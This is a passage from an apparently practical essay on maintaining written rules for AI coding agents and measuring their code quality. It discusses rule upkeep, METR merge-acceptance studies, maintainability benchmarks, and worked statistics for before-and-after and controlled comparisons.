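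The result depends heavily on how well the rule works. If corrections fall only to three a week, the net saving is 20 minutes a week and the team needs nine weeks to recover the 180 minutes. If the mistake happened only once a week before the rule, even a perfect rule would save no more time than its upkeep takes. And if a better model makes the rule unnecessary after four weeks, the team will have recovered only 160 of the 180 minutes.

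This is a good reason to group corrections before acting on them, and to keep maintenance time low. Ten minutes a week is negligible for one rule, but 30 rules would take five hours a week. The calculation leaves out the harm from mistakes that reviewers miss. A rule against guessed exchange rates may never save any reviewing time and still be worth maintaining if it once prevents a kettle from selling for a small fraction of its price.

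### Correcting and retiring rules

People who write a rule in response to a single case are likely to make it too general. In Richards's example, an expert records that an animal with black spots is a leopard, then meets a spotted toad. She can add an exception for toads, or block the rule and write a narrower one that also requires the animal to growl. Either works if a program applies the rules, but an agent has to read every exception, so once a rule has two or three, its owner should try to restate it more narrowly.

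Searching the existing rules before adding a new one will prevent many contradictions. When two rules conflict, PRAXIS uses a model to choose which to keep based on the evidence and confidence scores. That is reasonable for claims about how the code works, since someone can check them. But if the rules came from two engineers who want different things, the model's choice would only hide the disagreement, so whoever has authority over the question should settle it.

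Stale rules are harder to notice because a rule can go stale without anyone changing it. Lopopolo's team has a "doc-gardening" agent that looks for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them. This works well for descriptions, such as a list of database tables, but it is risky for standards. If the reliability document requires timeouts and agents have added 20 calls without them, updating the document to match the code would remove the requirement those calls violate. The team should mark which documents describe the code and which set standards for it. When the code doesn't meet a standard, a person should decide which to change.

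Reviewers' comments also reveal stale rules, but only after the rules have caused trouble. Between the sixth and seventh cycles at Salesforce, the conventions for skill file headers changed, but the generator kept following the old ones. Reviewers flagged the outdated guidance in five pull requests before the weekly job corrected it. Sechdeva presents this as a success because nobody had to audit the rules. If each rule had an owner, though, whoever changed the conventions would have known whom to tell, and the five contributors might have avoided the trouble.

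Better models make some rules unnecessary. Lopopolo said in London that anyone who doesn't retool completely with every new version of a model is missing out on what it can do. A team can start by removing all the written rules from a test copy of the repository and running each behavioural evaluation a few times. The new model still needs the rules for any evaluation it fails, and the team should run more tests before deleting the others. If an agent passes 20 out of 20 times without a rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), and lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 passes in a row. Twenty runs are enough for the yen prices, but the team should keep an automatic check for guessed exchange rates at checkout however well the model does.

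The team should keep a deleted rule in its own records, along with the rule's cases and evaluation. If the evaluation starts to fail after the next model change, it can quickly restore the rule.

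## Measuring whether agents' code meets the team's standards

A behavioural evaluation tests one rule on a few prepared tasks. A team that wants to know whether agents' everyday changes meet its standards has to measure those changes, and the easiest figures to collect are poor guides.

A test detects only what its author thought to check, and in SWE-Shield, passing the tests was almost unrelated to meeting a project's design constraints. Tests can also be too strict, like those that required "0-0-0" in the Django task. OpenAI notes that the tests in a pull request often validate one specific change. Counting lines of code is a worse measure, because an agent that copies a shared helper into three files writes more lines than one that calls the helper.

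The number of merged pull requests depends partly on how closely anyone reviewed them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories, most of them belonging to AI developers. About a fifth of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI had no formal review by anyone other than the author. The unreviewed share was typically higher for pull requests that did show traces of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active accounts probably explain most of it.

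### Whether maintainers would merge code that passes its tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has studied this question twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two mature open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, but METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged none ready to merge.

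Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other quality problems, such as brittle or verbose code. One didn't implement the core function correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to get each of the four ready to merge, about a third of the time the task had originally taken.

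The first study's sample of four was tiny, and its reviewers didn't maintain the projects. For the second study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. All three projects supply tasks for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real GitHub issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. METR didn't tell them which changes were human-written.

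The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

Unwritten standards explain only part of the gap. The maintainers rejected some patches for verbose code or for ignoring the project's standards, but they rejected others for failing to fix the issue or for breaking something else, problems the tests had missed. GPT-5 had more quality problems than the Claude models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

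The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to reviews. METR thinks that better prompts could resolve many of the quality problems. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the size of the gap probably doesn't apply to current agents. The 68% will remain useful for longer, because it shows that maintainers turned down about a third of the changes their own projects had accepted. A team therefore shouldn't expect any agent to reach 100%.

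Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, provides some evidence on newer models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote for the company. For each task, the maintainers specified which faults would block a merge. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and the rest earn points for meeting weighted criteria. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on a revised version of that set. The company selected the tasks for difficulty, so these scores don't estimate how much of an agent's ordinary work a team would accept.

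A test of a program's output can miss flaws in its code. One of the tasks asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. When a warning had several lines, Opus 4.8 printed the first through the new function and the others directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go there.

### What a flat revert rate misses

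Later reverts are one possible sign of bad changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month in April 2026, up from 21.2 in early 2025, but the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work did not rise.

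This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the code met the company's standards. A team reverts a change when somebody notices serious trouble and withdrawing the change is easier than repairing it. If someone at the online shop finds a network call without a timeout, they will add the timeout in a new pull request, and if nobody finds it, the code will stay as it is until a server hangs. A team also has little reason to revert clumsy code that works.

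At April 2026 levels of AI use, pull requests that fixed bugs had grown 2.6-fold per developer at the company, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones. But they found that after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

People also reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. When fewer people look for faults, a team may revert fewer changes even if the code is no better.

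### Five better measures

The measures below come closer to what a team wants to know. The examples are from a month in which the online shop's agents submitted 80 changes, except the last, which covers a year.

| Measure | Formula | The shop's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without edits | Changes merged exactly as the agent first submitted them / all changes submitted | 52 / 80 = 65% |
| Repeated corrections | Corrections of a mistake that a written standard already covered / all changes submitted | 8 / 80 = 10 per 100 changes |
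| Violations per applicable standard | Violations / pairs of a change and a standard that applies to it | 16 / 400 = 4% |
| Later rework | Changes that someone had to correct within 60 days of merging / all changes merged in the same period | 9 / 75 = 12% |
| Production incidents | Incidents that agents' changes caused / changes merged | 2 / 900 = 2.2 per 1,000 |

The first measure includes abandoned changes in the denominator because the team could otherwise raise its score by closing difficult changes. The score also rises when reviewers stop paying attention, which is another reason for an engineer to re-examine a random sample of accepted changes.

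The shop should divide repeated corrections by the number of changes. If it divided them by all corrections, preventing half of the *new* kinds of mistake would raise the figure even though the agents had improved.

Counting only applicable standards matters because the work varies. In a month of changes to button colours, agents would break the timeout rule less often simply because they wrote few network calls. The team should use the same list of standards for both periods it compares, because each added standard gives agents another way to fail. Either engineers or a reviewer agent they have calibrated against their own verdicts should do the counting. When engineers object to something the list doesn't cover, they should record the objection separately, since it may reflect an unwritten standard.

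The people counting violations will miss some. The team can estimate how many by planting known violations among the changes, as it would to test a lint rule. If the counters find eight of ten planted violations, the 16 violations in the table probably mean the actual total is about 20.

Rework should exclude edits made because the requirements changed. The shop also has to wait until every change in the group has been live for 60 days, or the newest code will look best.

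Incidents matter most but are too rare to help much in the short term. With two incidents in 900 changes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 8 per 1,000, so the shop couldn't detect it even if the rate halved from one year to the next.

Several of these measures are worth tracking together. Jarmak reviewed research and practice on coding agents and found that improving one part of a system often doesn't improve the final outcome. If violations fall but rework doesn't, the team may be enforcing standards that make little difference.

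### Maintainability over many successive changes

Sixty days is too short to show whether agents are gradually making a codebase harder to change. Researchers have tried to speed up the process by giving agents long series of changes to make.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had 15 models write 36 programs from scratch and then extend them, in 196 steps altogether. At each step, the agent received only the new requirements and its own earlier code. No model got every step of any program right. The researchers also measured what they call structural erosion, the tendency of a program's complexity to pile up in a few functions:

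weight of a function = number of separate paths through it × √(lines of code)

erosion = weight of functions with more than 10 paths / weight of all functions

Suppose a program has eleven functions. Ten of them have 4 paths and 16 lines each, so each weighs 4 × 4 = 16 and together they weigh 160. The eleventh has 16 paths and 100 lines, and also weighs 160. The program's erosion is 50%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, but in only 53% of the 473 open-source Python projects whose histories the researchers examined for comparison. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the projects' code. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers compared new programs with established ones and treated a step in the benchmark like a sampled commit in a project's history. The share of repetitive or needlessly wordy code rose about as often as erosion did.

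Written instructions helped only partly. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of sloppy patterns, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps it got completely right also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Instructions generally didn't slow the decline in quality from one step to the next, so a team that measures quality soon after adding them could see a large improvement and miss the continuing decline.

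Erosion is also only a proxy, because it doesn't show whether the next change will be harder to make. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested that more directly in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* in November. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects, and ten models attempted each chain eight times. Each request started a new conversation, but the agent worked on the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests checked the work after each request, but the agent wasn't told the result.

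On average, the final code passed all the hidden tests in 51% of attempts, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Agents completed all 20 requests without a failure or broken test about 39% of the time, which matches an independent 4.6% chance of failure on each request (0.954²⁰).

When all the earlier work had passed its tests, models completed the next request nearly as often on their own code as on the developers' code, with a gap of at most 3.6 percentage points for any model. Undetected mistakes lowered completion rates much more. Opus 5.5 completed 96.5% of requests when no earlier request was still failing and 78.1% when three or more were. Some of that difference arises because failures cluster around hard requests. But on the same requests, agents still failed 9 to 19 points more often on code with an undetected mistake than on the developers' code.

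Telling agents after each failure only that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the code, raised average completion from 51% to 59%, which recovered part of the loss. This is a reason for teams to measure early and often, before agents build on a faulty change.

The two studies are compatible, because code can become more convoluted without preventing an agent from making the next 20 changes. Cuadron and Gupta's hidden tests don't measure readability, and humans had written most of the code their projects started with. At the rate Tessl reports for Lopopolo's team, one engineer merges 20 changes in less than two days.

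Other benchmarks cover longer stretches of development. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) chains agents' work across 98 milestones, and pass rates fell from 80% to 38%, according to Orlanski and colleagues. The 100 tasks in *SWE-CI* (2026) each span 233 days of a project's history on average, and agents score better if their early decisions make later changes easier. It found that leading models still struggled to maintain code quality over such periods. Both benchmarks appeared in March 2026, so newer models may do better.

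### What OpenAI's account leaves open

Lopopolo's team has worked with agents on one codebase for longer than any of these experiments simulated in full, so its experience would be valuable evidence on maintainability. His article reports the amount of code and the number of pull requests and users, but none of the five measures above.

Six days after the article appeared, Böckeler wrote that all the measures it described were meant to improve internal quality and maintainability, and that she found "verification of functionality and behaviour" missing. She added that OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, she called functional behaviour "the elephant in the room" for agents in general, because most people who give agents a lot of freedom rely on AI-written tests.

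The criticism is fair, though Lopopolo does discuss the subject in the article. He describes agents that start the application, reproduce a bug, record a video of it, fix it and record a second video of the result. He doesn't report how often the features worked as intended or how many faults reached users. A team could adopt all his checks and still not know whether its agents build the right thing.

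He acknowledges limits besides the repository's newness. He says the agents' ability to complete a feature from one prompt depends heavily on the repository's structure and tools, and may not carry over to other repositories without similar investment. The team also doesn't know how coherent the architecture will stay over years, since the article covers only five months.

The age of the codebase may matter a lot. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI tools raised developers' output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was about 12% and not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. Böckeler suspects that adding this many checks to some old codebases would not be worth the effort, and compares it to running a code analysis tool for the first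 time and being overwhelmed by alerts.

### A before-and-after comparison

Suppose the online shop wants to know whether writing down its standards has helped. In the month before it did so, 12 of 80 changes broke at least one standard on a fixed list. In the month after, 5 of 80 did. The rate fell from 15% to 6.25%, a drop of 8.75 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

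= 0.0875 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/80 + 0.0625 × 0.9375/80)

≈ 0.0875 ± 0.0945

or about −0.7 to 18.2 points. The interval includes zero, so the figures are compatible with a large improvement, with no change and even with a very slight deterioration. They don't show that the standards failed, either. The shop simply has too little data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 15% to 6.25%, it would need about 190 changes in each period.

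More data wouldn't solve the other problem, which is that something else may have caused the fall. Suppose the shop switched to a newer model in the same month. It could then take the old tasks and run them again under all four combinations of model and standards. The results might look like this:

| Changes that broke a standard | Without the written standards | With the written standards |
|---|---|---|
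| Old model | 12 of 80 | 11 of 80 |
| New model | 6 of 80 | 5 of 80 |

Here the new model accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The before-and-after comparison can't show this, because it contains only the top left and bottom right figures, and neither would change if all of the improvement had come from the standards.

He and his colleagues ran into this problem with far more data. They tried to separate the effects of three model releases from the effect of developers' growing use of AI. As a check, they added an imaginary release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

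The tasks may also have become easier, or the reviewers less strict. Teams also tend to write down standards after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway.

### What a controlled comparison needs

The shop can avoid most of these problems by using the rerun test on all its written standards at once instead of on a single rule. Agents would attempt many tasks with and without the standards, under the same precautions as before. The tasks shouldn't include any the team used to write the standards.

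Using the same tasks in both conditions also makes better use of a small sample, as Jarmak points out, because the analysis can compare results task by task. Suppose that the agent again breaks a standard in 12 of 80 tasks without the written standards and in 5 of 80 with them. If 4 tasks went wrong both times, then 8 went wrong only without the standards and 1 only with them. The other 71 tasks had the same result in both conditions, so they don't help to show which is better. If the standards made no difference, each of the nine remaining tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would be

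p = 2 × (9 + 1) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.04

The totals are the same as in the before-and-after comparison, but now they are fairly good evidence of an improvement. If no task had gone wrong both times, the split would have been 12 to 5 and p would have been about 0.14.

Comparisons that involve developers' real work are harder to control. In a trial that allowed AI for some tasks and not for others, METR (2026) found that some developers were less likely to finish the tasks without AI, and one finished none of them. Some also reported that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions. The shop should therefore choose the tasks before randomly deciding which ones get the written standards, and should count unfinished tasks in the results.

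Rerunning old tasks can't measure later rework or production incidents, because nobody deploys the code. To measure them, the team would have to assign new tasks at random to agents with and without the written standards, merge the code and track it for months. The two groups would also need to work in separate parts of the codebase, because agents without the standards could otherwise pick them up by copying code from agents that had them.
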